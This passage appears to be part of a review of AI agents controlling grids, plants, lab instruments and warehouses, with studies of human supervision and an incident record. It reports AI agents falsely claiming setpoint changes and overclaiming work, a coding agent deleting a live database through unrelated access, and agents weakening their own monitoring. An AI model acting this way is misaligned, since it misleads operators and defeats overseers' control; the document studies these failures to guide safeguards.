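| No protection | 0.07% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Digital-twin detector with repair | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Plain safety filter | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

The plain filter prevented every violation but wasted 53 per cent more energy than GridAnchor, and its operating cost over the 16 days was about €7,500 higher. This is probably because the filter keeps a safety margin at every step, whereas GridAnchor had to adjust the action in only 6.4 per cent of steps. For an operator that cares only about voltage, the filter is the simpler choice and does not depend on detecting anything.

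The case for GridAnchor over the simpler detectors is weak. The digital-twin detector, which runs the agents' figures through a conventional power-flow calculation, left almost no violations and curtailed slightly less energy than GridAnchor. Bahi and Masrur report no statistically significant difference in violations between GridAnchor and the detectors. Most of the protection seems to come from some physical test and a way to repair the action.

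Errors passed along the chain also rarely led to unsafe actions. Of 257 errors planted in the forecaster and the estimator, only three did. Most unsafe actions came from the agent that issued the commands, so an operator that can run only one check should place it on that agent.

A check that relies on the same data as the agent can make the same mistakes. One detector compared the forecaster with five other forecasting models trained on the same records and flagged only 19 per cent of the forecaster's mistakes, because the other models tended to make them too. GridAnchor caught 27 per cent of them. A wrong forecast for one node barely shows in the measurements available at that moment.

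### Learned controllers after a line failure

Malik trained reinforcement-learning controllers on a small simulated transmission grid, then disconnected a line. A run ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps. A plain controller lasted 50 steps on average. With a shield, a program that simulates one step ahead and replaces unsafe actions, it lasted 158. A third version, which had the shield and chose among broader, prepared actions, lasted all 200.

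The shield overrode the second controller about 24 times per run and the third only once in every four runs, so the third succeeded mostly because of the actions it chose itself. The shield failed to keep the second controller within the limits, under which the most heavily loaded line reached an average of 114 per cent of capacity. Simulating only one step can miss an overload that builds up gradually, and after an outage there may be no safe action left.

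The benefit disappeared on a larger grid that the controllers had not seen in training. The plain controller also lasted all 200 steps there, and its peak load was almost the same as the full system's. That test contained no forced outage, so it may have been too easy to show a difference.

These results deserve less weight than the others. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, and it contradicts itself about the shield, which searches for the nearest safe action in the main text but does nothing in the appendix.

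Language models have had mixed results on grid faults. In a case study by Rojas and colleagues, an agent that called conventional solvers repaired 17 of 39 simulated faults and cut the total number of limit violations by 52 per cent. In the group's car-charging study, a language model that calculated the schedule itself left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that passed the calculation to an optimiser, which supports the group's rule against letting the model do the arithmetic.

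### Faults, sensors and people missing from the simulators

The chemical-plant agents faced faults that their designers had anticipated. Every dangerous scenario in Alhazmi's experiment had a predefined remedy among the available options, and in OperAItor the agents picked from a catalogue that contained the faults the researchers had planted. A real plant can receive the wrong raw material or develop a leak in a place that no catalogue lists. Bahi and Masrur came closest to testing unanticipated faults, by removing one type of error at a time from GridAnchor's training. The detection score changed little for six of the eight types, but for slow drifts it fell from 0.90 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

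The simulated sensors were also more reliable than those in a real plant. Alhazmi added measurement noise but no faulty instruments. OperAItor does include a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The control loop aims for a reading of 3.0 bar, which corresponds to a true pressure of 4.2 bar. The simulated safety system uses the true pressure and acts at 4.0 bar. If its own sensor had the same fault, the reading would be 3.0 bar and the system would not act.

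The simulation checks in OperAItor used a perfect model of the plant. GridAnchor's results suggest how a less accurate model affects such checks. Its repair program needed a voltage margin wide enough to cover 95 per cent of prediction errors, but a margin calculated from error-free estimates covered only 33 per cent in the situations where the program had to step in. The researchers had to make the margin almost four times as wide because the voltage estimates were least accurate when something had already gone wrong.

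These simulations include almost no people. In OperAItor, a simulated shift operator only asks for the interlocks to be reset, every five minutes after the faults have cleared. In a real control room, an operator might respond to the same alarm as the agent. If each cuts the feed by 25 per cent, the plant runs at 56 per cent of its normal rate instead of the intended 75. Maintenance staff may also have put a loop in manual or closed a valve that the agent treats as open. Alhazmi compared the language model only with other software, so it is still unknown whether it handles these emergencies better than the operators it would replace.

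## Experiments with agents on a working plant

Working plants have complications that the simulators lacked, such as unreliable sensors, other users and incomplete records. Few researchers have let a language model change settings in a working plant. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* covers 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. A study that Joo and Kim published in October 2026 tested separately whether agents could interpret a plant's data correctly and whether they could run the plant.

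### The plant

The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as similar systems do for industrial dry rooms. A rotor containing a drying agent removes moisture until the air's frost point is near −40 °C. About two thirds of the dried air then flows through a cooling coil, electric heaters and a humidifier to the chamber. Heaters bring the rest to about 130 °C, and it drives the moisture back out of the rotor. The equipment is commercial, a PLC runs it, and several research groups use it every day.

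Some of the plant's sensor readings are misleading. A dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads too high, and the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 per cent, where the plant mostly operates. Joo and Kim put such facts into a structured description of the plant, along with the links between machines, the normal operating ranges and lessons from past incidents. They used this description to generate a text of about 45,000 characters for the agent's prompt.

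### Nine tasks from the plant's past

Joo and Kim preregistered the first part of the study, fixing the hypotheses before running it. The agents worked on old data and could not change anything. Five tasks asked them to interpret readings on the plant's display, and four asked them to explain a real incident. Each task had a trap, a wrong answer that the data made plausible. In one incident, for example, the drying unit's own automatic control had stopped the unit twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault.

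Over 1,304 trials, Joo and Kim varied the information they gave four open-weight models about the plant. Agents given only the names and units of the readings avoided the trap in 60.5 per cent of trials. Agents given the text avoided it in 80.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain of about 20 percentage points is wide, from 3 to 38, largely because there were only nine tasks.

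The gain came from tasks whose answers were in the text. In three of these, the rate at which agents avoided the trap rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In four other tasks, the agents avoided the trap every time even without the text. The text did not cover the lessons of the last two tasks, where the rate changed by +13 and −3 points. The text therefore worked as a reference book, and the study gives little reason to expect it to help with a fault that nobody has written down.

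Small models gained about as much as large ones. The table shows the average share of available points that each model earned.

| Model | Parameters | Names and units only | With the text | With query tools instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| EXAONE 4.5 | 33 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 billion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

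Joo and Kim predicted that larger models would gain more, but the results did not support this. Moderate differences are still possible, because the estimates are imprecise and GLM-5.2 had less room to improve. The smallest model with the text did better than the largest without it, which is useful for a plant that keeps its data on site and can only run a small model there.

In the last column, the agents had to look up the knowledge themselves. GLM-5.2 did so in every trial, and its score did not drop. EXAONE looked something up in only 2 of 27 trials, and Qwen gave no answer in 13. The agents searched the plant's operating journal in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When Joo and Kim removed an incident's lesson from the text but left it in the journal, the score fell by about 0.2. Engineers therefore can't assume that an agent will read a manual just because it has access to it.

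### Fourteen live runs

In the second part, the agents changed setpoints on the running plant. They could reach the equipment only through the action check. GLM-5.2 attempted both tasks, and gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI, also attempted the first. In each run the agent was allowed to change one setpoint, but Joo and Kim did not tell it which one or within what limits, so it had to learn both from the check's refusals.

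In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It succeeded in all eight within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C, and it succeeded in four of them after roughly an hour.

The two failed runs started on weekdays, after other groups' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its resting temperature, so it tended to cool while the agent was supposed to warm it. In one run the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Neither run shows whether the target was achievable.

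The action check received 61 commands and refused 25 of them:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 |
| Refused: setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Refused: total change above the limit | 9 |
| Refused: single step too large | 1 |

Two more commands named a setpoint that the plant does not allow anyone to write, and failed before they reached the check.

Many of these refusals resulted from the experiment's design, which made the agents guess which setpoint they could use. Eleven of the 15 wrong guesses were the chilled-water setpoint, a reasonable choice because the plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that knows how a plant fits together finds more settings to change, so better knowledge does not reduce the need for a list of permitted ones. The refusals for excessive total change are more worrying. In one temperature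 run, the agent kept requesting further changes after it had reached the limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

The live runs were an easy test of control. The agent had to move one variable in one direction on a plant that responds over minutes or hours, and at worst a mistake would have spoiled an experiment. In one dew-point run, a single accepted change was enough. A simple rule might have done as well, but Joo and Kim did not compare the agent with one or with a human operator. The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would be 57 to 98 per cent. Nobody else changed a setting during the runs, so they don't show how an agent and an operator would share control.

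### Setpoint changes that never happened

In one temperature run, apparently the one with no commands, the agent reported five setpoint changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes but had made none of them. For four, it gave the value it had supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times attributed the difference to the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes that they had not made.

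Joo and Kim also checked the factual claims in each response against the information the agent had received in that turn. The share of unsupported claims in a run ranged from 24 to 68 per cent with GLM-5.2 and from 4 to 19 per cent with gpt-5.6-sol. Some of these claims may have been true, because a correct reading remembered from an earlier turn could also count as unsupported. One of the two AI judges was gpt-5.6-sol, but the other judge's scores followed almost the same pattern from run to run.

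Much of the difference probably comes from how often the models read the plant's data. GLM-5.2 often answered without reading any, while gpt-5.6-sol read data in every turn. In two runs, the software put the current readings in each prompt and prompted GLM-5.2 again when it replied without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims was then 31 to 38 per cent, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs.

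False reports are common in office work too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. In 68 per cent of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80 per cent of those it either claimed a complete review or did not mention that it had skipped files. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value or an excuse in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, but they reported the failure honestly when the software stated it clearly. Clear error messages are therefore worth adding, but they would not have prevented the five invented changes in Korea, because the agent there had sent no command that could fail.

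An agent's report and its commands are separate outputs, so a model can write that it raised a setpoint without sending the command. The action check creates a log entry only when a command arrives. An operator who believed the five reports would conclude that the chamber was not responding to its controls, and might send a technician to repair a working heater or raise the setpoint by hand. After an accident, investigators would look for its cause in changes that never took place. Joo and Kim therefore conclude that the check's log has to be the record of what was done.

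A log of commands can also be incomplete. At a coating machine in a Chinese university laboratory, the control software accepted a wrongly formatted command, then discarded it without logging anything. The power supply stayed off, but the program that had sent the command treated the supply as on. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a read-back like the one at the Korean plant.

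### Agents that operate scientific instruments

Laboratories have published more about their experience with such agents than factories have. The clearest benefit is quicker preparation. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations, and losing its beam stops work for at least half an hour. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues asked an agent there to write and run a program that moved magnets while measuring the beam's size (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, 2025). Preparation took minutes instead of several hours. Operators had to approve all write access to the control system. At another X-ray facility, where a basic set-up had previously taken about six hours, a scientist working with a team of agents set up three automated experiments in 52, 35 and 16 minutes (*Auditable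 Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, 2026).

There is less evidence that agents get better results than people. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026) compares manual tuning of four ion sources with tuning by a supervised agent. The agent produced a beam in 310 of 360 attempts (86.1 per cent) and people in 1,421 of 1,695 (83.8 per cent). The difference is about the size of its standard error, so the agent did roughly as well as the people.

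Penkov and colleagues had an agent write recipes for X-ray mirrors made of alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of each pair of layers had to be within 3 per cent of the target. The recipe passed every software check, but the first two mirrors were about 20 per cent too thick because carbon was building up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected the timing, and the next two mirrors were off by 2.3 and 0.8 per cent. In another run, the operator forgot to load a sample, and the machine completed the recipe on an empty holder without raising an alarm. The agent made false statements here too, for instance that it had deposited part of a layer when it had deposited nothing, but none of them affected a recipe. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 defects in the software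 and set-up.

The agent in *PACE-SIMS* (2026) ran a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies the atoms in a sample, for 6.7 hours without intervention. Earlier in the session, an operator had to realign the instrument before the measurements passed quality control. In *HERA* (2026), an agent testing quantum devices stopped when it detected an unexpected leakage current, even though the voltage was within its limits. It continued only after the operator judged the leakage acceptable.

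Other errors are harder for an agent to notice. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built a control panel for moving samples. It marked one motor as uncertain but assigned another control to the wrong device without warning the scientist, who had to correct both. Older models were also weak at reading images. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) found that human feedback improved the commands agents wrote for an X-ray microscope at Argonne National Laboratory, but not their reading of its images.

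### Practice and recommendations at Argonne

Du and colleagues describe experience at Argonne and offer advice for other facilities. In practice, agents on Argonne's accelerator mostly read data. They can change settings during a few well-defined measurements. In one of these, a test of beam quality, the agent chooses the configuration and an existing program carries out the scan. The decision that has worked best is keeping the agent separate from the tools that control the instruments, which has let staff replace language models several times without changing the control code.

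Du and colleagues' recommendations go further than the accelerator's current practice. For example, they recommend a shared lock on each instrument, but the accelerator's agent software cannot yet resolve a conflict between two agents. This has not caused trouble so far because the agents have limited write access. Du and colleagues also propose connecting agents across the facility through a central hub, which does not exist yet.

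Like Joo and Kim, they would not accept an agent's statement that a task is complete in place of the execution record. They add that after a lost connection, the software should find out what happened to a command before sending it again. Otherwise, if the first command got through and only the reply was lost, resending an instruction to move a motor by 5 mm would move it 10 mm in total.

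## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Many of the AI systems described so far depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Operators at the Advanced Light Source approve an agent's write access, and Swissgrid's staff monitor the Autopilot. Rules on AI often assume that such approval or monitoring protects the plant. Decades before language models existed, psychologists were asking whether people can do either job well.

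### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons to doubt that people can supervise automated systems well. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, with little practice at either.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when taking over, when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to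 work this out, but someone responding to an alarm may not have that long.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens. An alarm system can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

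Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank springs a leak, its level controller opens the inlet valve to compensate. The level reading stays normal until the valve can open no further, and then the level falls. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements. In this example, that would mean an alarm on the valve's position as well as on the level.

A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can. The person then can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. For example, the cooling controller from Google DeepMind and Trane examined up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. An operator could see that the chosen water temperature was within its limits, but not whether the controller had calculated it correctly.

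To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. At the Yokkaichi distillation column, half an hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift would reduce the steam saving only from 40 per cent to about 37.5 per cent, assuming manual control uses as much steam as it did before automation. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice from real failures.

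### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested ways to support operators on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four groups and analysed results from 87. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well. The assistant detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

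Every participant handled three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank, and the group with the AI reacted to these and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone (p < 0.001). The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. The AI made no significant difference to errors in this harder case, although with 21 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

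Ranking the alarms did seem to help in the flood, where fewer people failed than with the ordinary list (p = 0.034). This is only suggestive, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two results at that level.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people on the same simulator, probably from the same experiment. With the AI, participants were faster and reported less workload, but they scored lower on situational awareness, their understanding of what the plant was doing. (The paper's abstract states the opposite.) Eye tracking showed that they focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures. The consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear control-room experiment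 with 32 graduate students, in which a support tool cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

These results fit part of Bainbridge's argument. The AI helped most with the easier faults, and its users seemed to know less about the state of the plant. But each session lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, and most volunteers were students with no long-practised skill to lose, so the experiments can't show how years of supervising automation affect an experienced operator.

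### AI advice in grid control rooms

The evidence from power grids comes from fewer people. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions to suggest ways of preventing overloads over the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the set tasks, four without help. Three operators also rated their workload, at practically zero, but the researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results in the first test. The study shows that GridOptions is easy to use, but it doesn't show that the tool improves decisions, because nobody did the tasks without it.

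*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared work with and without AI advice, but had only one participant, an experienced power engineer. In a simulated control room, he had to prevent overloads that would follow if a piece of equipment failed. The advice made no significant difference to his speed, and his heart rate suggested that it slightly increased his mental effort early in each trial. He often disregarded the recommendations, which differed from normal practice and identified equipment by number instead of substation name. Bainbridge describes a similar result from 1980, when computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

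| Study | Participants | Errors with AI | Speed with AI | Workload with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazu and colleagues | 87, mostly students | No significant change | Faster in two of three faults | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47, probably overlapping with the above | Similar consequences | Faster | Lower |
| Viebahn and colleagues | 8 senior grid operators | No failures; no comparison | No comparison | Near zero for 3 operators; no comparison |
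| Wenskovitch and colleagues | 1 power engineer | – | No significant change | Slightly higher at first |

Grid operators may also be less idle than Bainbridge's argument supposes. In a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Svensson found from interviews and questionnaires that a more volatile grid has shifted their work from monitoring to action. This work keeps them in practice, though not necessarily at the tasks an AI has taken over.

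### When the advice is wrong

Viebahn and colleagues did not test how operators respond to poor advice, and Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the best available. Other fields have better data on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. It leads people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

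In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

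*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the US Military Academy on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

These rates look low partly because they are shares of all assessments, apparently including those where the advice was right. If the AI had been wrong in one of every five pathology assessments, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38 of 112 such cases, or 34 per cent. Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. An operator who sees the AI's proposal first has no answer of their own to compare it with and may accept it more readily. For rare, serious decisions, a plant could ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

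People who have the final decision don't always exercise independent judgement. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that the crews had final authority to fire both times but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar.

### Alarm load

Operators who supervise an AI usually have to handle alarms too. EEMUA 191, a guideline from an association of industrial equipment users, recommends that an operator receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. Plants can far exceed this. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery had more than 2 million alarms a month. After engineers tracked down alarms that kept switching on and off or stayed on during normal operation, the monthly total fell below 50,000.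 The figures come from Emerson, which supplied the software for the project.

A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the totals work out as follows:

before: 2,000,000 / 4,320 ≈ 463 alarms per ten minutes

after: 50,000 / 4,320 ≈ 12 alarms per ten minutes

Both figures are for the whole refinery, not for one operator. If the alarms were spread evenly, 12 operators on duty could handle the new total within the guideline, but the old total would have required 463. Emerson states that alarm rates now meet the guideline, but checking this would require knowing how many operators were on duty and how many alarms each received.

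An average alarm rate can also hide an alarm flood. An operator who receives no alarms for eight hours and then 48 in ten minutes has averaged just under one per ten minutes. AI can add to the load. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and may lead to further mistakes.

### Approving every action

When a person approves every action, they can stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment, and it is clear who made the decision. This suits infrequent decisions that can wait, such as taking a power line out of service.

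Requiring an operator to approve each action works poorly for frequent adjustments. The Google DeepMind and Trane controller acted every five minutes. At that rate, one cooling plant would generate 288 approval requests a day, twice the rate EEMUA 191 recommends for alarms. Reviewing each for one minute would take nearly five hours a day. If one proposal in 1,000 were bad, the operator would see a bad one about every three and a half days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then. Google's and Swissgrid's operators both found that even carrying out recommendations took too much effort.

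Approval also takes time. According to IIoT World's summary of a report by the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, approving every "micro-adjustment" creates a "latency risk" in fast, safety-critical settings. This is true when a process can reach its limit before a person has read the proposal, but the delay matters little for a test chamber that takes hours to warm up. Conventional controllers can also already make many of the fastest adjustments.

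A different kind of request may keep the operator more involved. GridOptions shows the evidence for and against several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) argues that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes that in an emergency the operator should set the constraints, let the AI search for plans within them, and then choose one of those plans. This is a design study, so an experiment is still needed to test whether operators catch more bad plans this way.

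A plant can measure how well operator approval protects against bad AI proposals by including some in simulator training. If operators rejected 45 out of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate would be about 78 to 97 per cent. Missing one in ten would make them only as reliable as the weakest safety system that meets SIL 1. The test should be run on a simulator because, as Bainbridge warns, operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failure rate.

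### Approving only the exceptions

An agent can instead handle routine actions alone and ask a person about the rest. If 1 per cent of the cooling controller's actions needed approval, the operator would receive about three requests a day and could study each one.

Deciding what counts as an exception is difficult. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), grid-control agents can warn the operator, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an agent that does so when its confidence in an action is low. Such an agent gives warnings only about mistakes it can detect. The Korean agent, for example, did not detect that it had never made the setpoint changes it reported. A separate action check is a safer way to select exceptions, using fixed rules based on, for example, the size of a change or the distance to a limit.

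Bad actions that satisfy those rules still go through without review. The operator who receives a request may also have lost track of the process, so the request should include recent trends and the time left to decide.

### Watching with the power to stop

Watching the AI delays nothing and frees the operator from routine requests. The main objection is that a problem can grow before the operator notices it, especially if automatic control hides it. Suppose an operator looks at a screen every 20 minutes and needs five minutes to understand a fault and stop the AI. If a fault takes 15 minutes to reach a safety limit, the operator can stop the AI in time only if the next look comes within ten minutes of the fault starting, which happens half the time. The chance is lower if the fault isn't obvious at first sight.

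Well-chosen alerts can improve those odds. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested an assistant that could send people only a limited number of messages during a time-critical task. Participants with the assistant were better at telling real problems from spurious ones, and those who had known least about the situation gained most. Such alerts may therefore help a supervisor who has lost track of the plant's state. They should come from a program separate from the agent, because an agent working from a wrong estimate of that state may fail to report a problem.

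Having a person watch the system is reasonable for the Swiss Autopilot, whose mistakes mainly cost money, but it offers little protection where an error can injure someone within seconds.

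## Recorded incidents and the harm they caused

News searches up to early December 2026 found no public case of an LLM agent physically damaging equipment or injuring anyone in plants, warehouses or power grids. The searches did not systematically cover incident databases, so they could have missed one. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence of safety, because few LLM agents have had permission to change anything on working equipment.

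Older automation has a longer record than AI agents, so most of the incidents below involve driverless vehicles or fixed rules. They are precedents for what could go wrong with an AI agent. Harm can arise in four ways. The software may choose badly despite having correct information, or choose sensibly based on information that is false or out of date. Several machines or people may each decide sensibly but cause harm together. An outsider may also manipulate the system.

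### Wrong decisions

The closest case involving an LLM agent caused only digital harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a US company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It found an unrelated connection to the company's cloud provider that allowed deletions, and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume also held the latest backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

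PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's settings, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken. The provider's system did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and nothing restricted the connection to the test environment. A list of permitted actions, like the one at the Korean air-handling plant, would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported another digital case, in which two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour (Reuters, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that such losses of control were so far "occurring in cyberspace" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

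Public records of incidents involving physical machines often don't show whether the software made a wrong decision. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London. About 800 staff left before firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021). Around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders.

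Ocado said a collision of three robots appeared to have caused the fire at its Erith warehouse, according to Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. The fire brigade's notice lists the cause as still under investigation. Neither source explains why the robots collided, which matters because a bad routing command, a false position reading and a broken wheel would each need a different remedy.

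In June 2021, a US worker was working on an automated guided vehicle when a second one struck him with its forks and broke his leg. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which relies on a workplace-safety document, gives no cause. Stopping nearby vehicles while he worked would probably have prevented the injury, but the entry doesn't show whether the site had a rule requiring this.

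### Sound decisions on false or outdated data

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell within four minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon. Each was about to land when its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, wrongly indicated that it was already on the ground. The software then cut power to the propellers, as it should after a landing, while one drone was 66 metres up and the other 56. Nobody was hurt.

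Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that a software update made the drones' lidar more prone to error in rain. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also blamed the update in its finding of probable cause, which RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces.

The previous model had two metal switches underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. According to a person familiar with the design, the drone registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. A second lidar would have been much less useful, because the same rain and update would have affected both. Amazon disputes that the old switches would have prevented the crashes, and says it has found other ways to replicate the switches' function. In March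 2025 the US aviation regulator approved changes to the altitude sensing, which Amazon says now combines several inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

At the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents supervised a simulated timber dryer in which a moisture sensor slowly drifted. None of the models identified the fault, and the timber spoiled without any alarm, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*.

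Data can also be correct when someone collects it and wrong a few hours later. On 1 October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's account, in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), gives the following sequence:

1. At about 06:58, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops and found no obstacles.
2. Between 07:30 and 08:00, a construction crew raised a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drones' base.
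3. At 09:49, a drone on a planned route about 200 feet above the ground hit the crane, which reached about 197 feet.
4. While the crane operator was assessing the damage, a second drone hit the crane.

A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt and the crane had no structural damage. Amazon scanned for obstacles only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised just after the first scan could go unnoticed for about five hours. In its account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the drone's sensors failed to prevent the collision, or mention any rule that would have grounded other drones on the route once the first stopped transmitting. Such a rule might have saved the second drone. Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and said it would restart them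 the following day, after an internal review.

Two Western Australian mineworkers had a narrow escape because a control system had incomplete information about the site. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator, DMIRS, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and several vehicles lost their connection. The system placed a safety zone around those vehicles, which caused two driverless trucks to stop. Staff wrongly assumed that these trucks had also lost their connection and couldn't move, so they sent two workers to drive them away manually.

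Meanwhile, staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the safety zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command. The trucks could not detect the people about to board. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One worker reached the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

The trucks were safe to approach in one kind of stop but not in another, called "exception mode". Lights on the trucks showed which kind of stop they were in, but the workers didn't check them. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable on site, and assess the risks before letting staff override safety controls.

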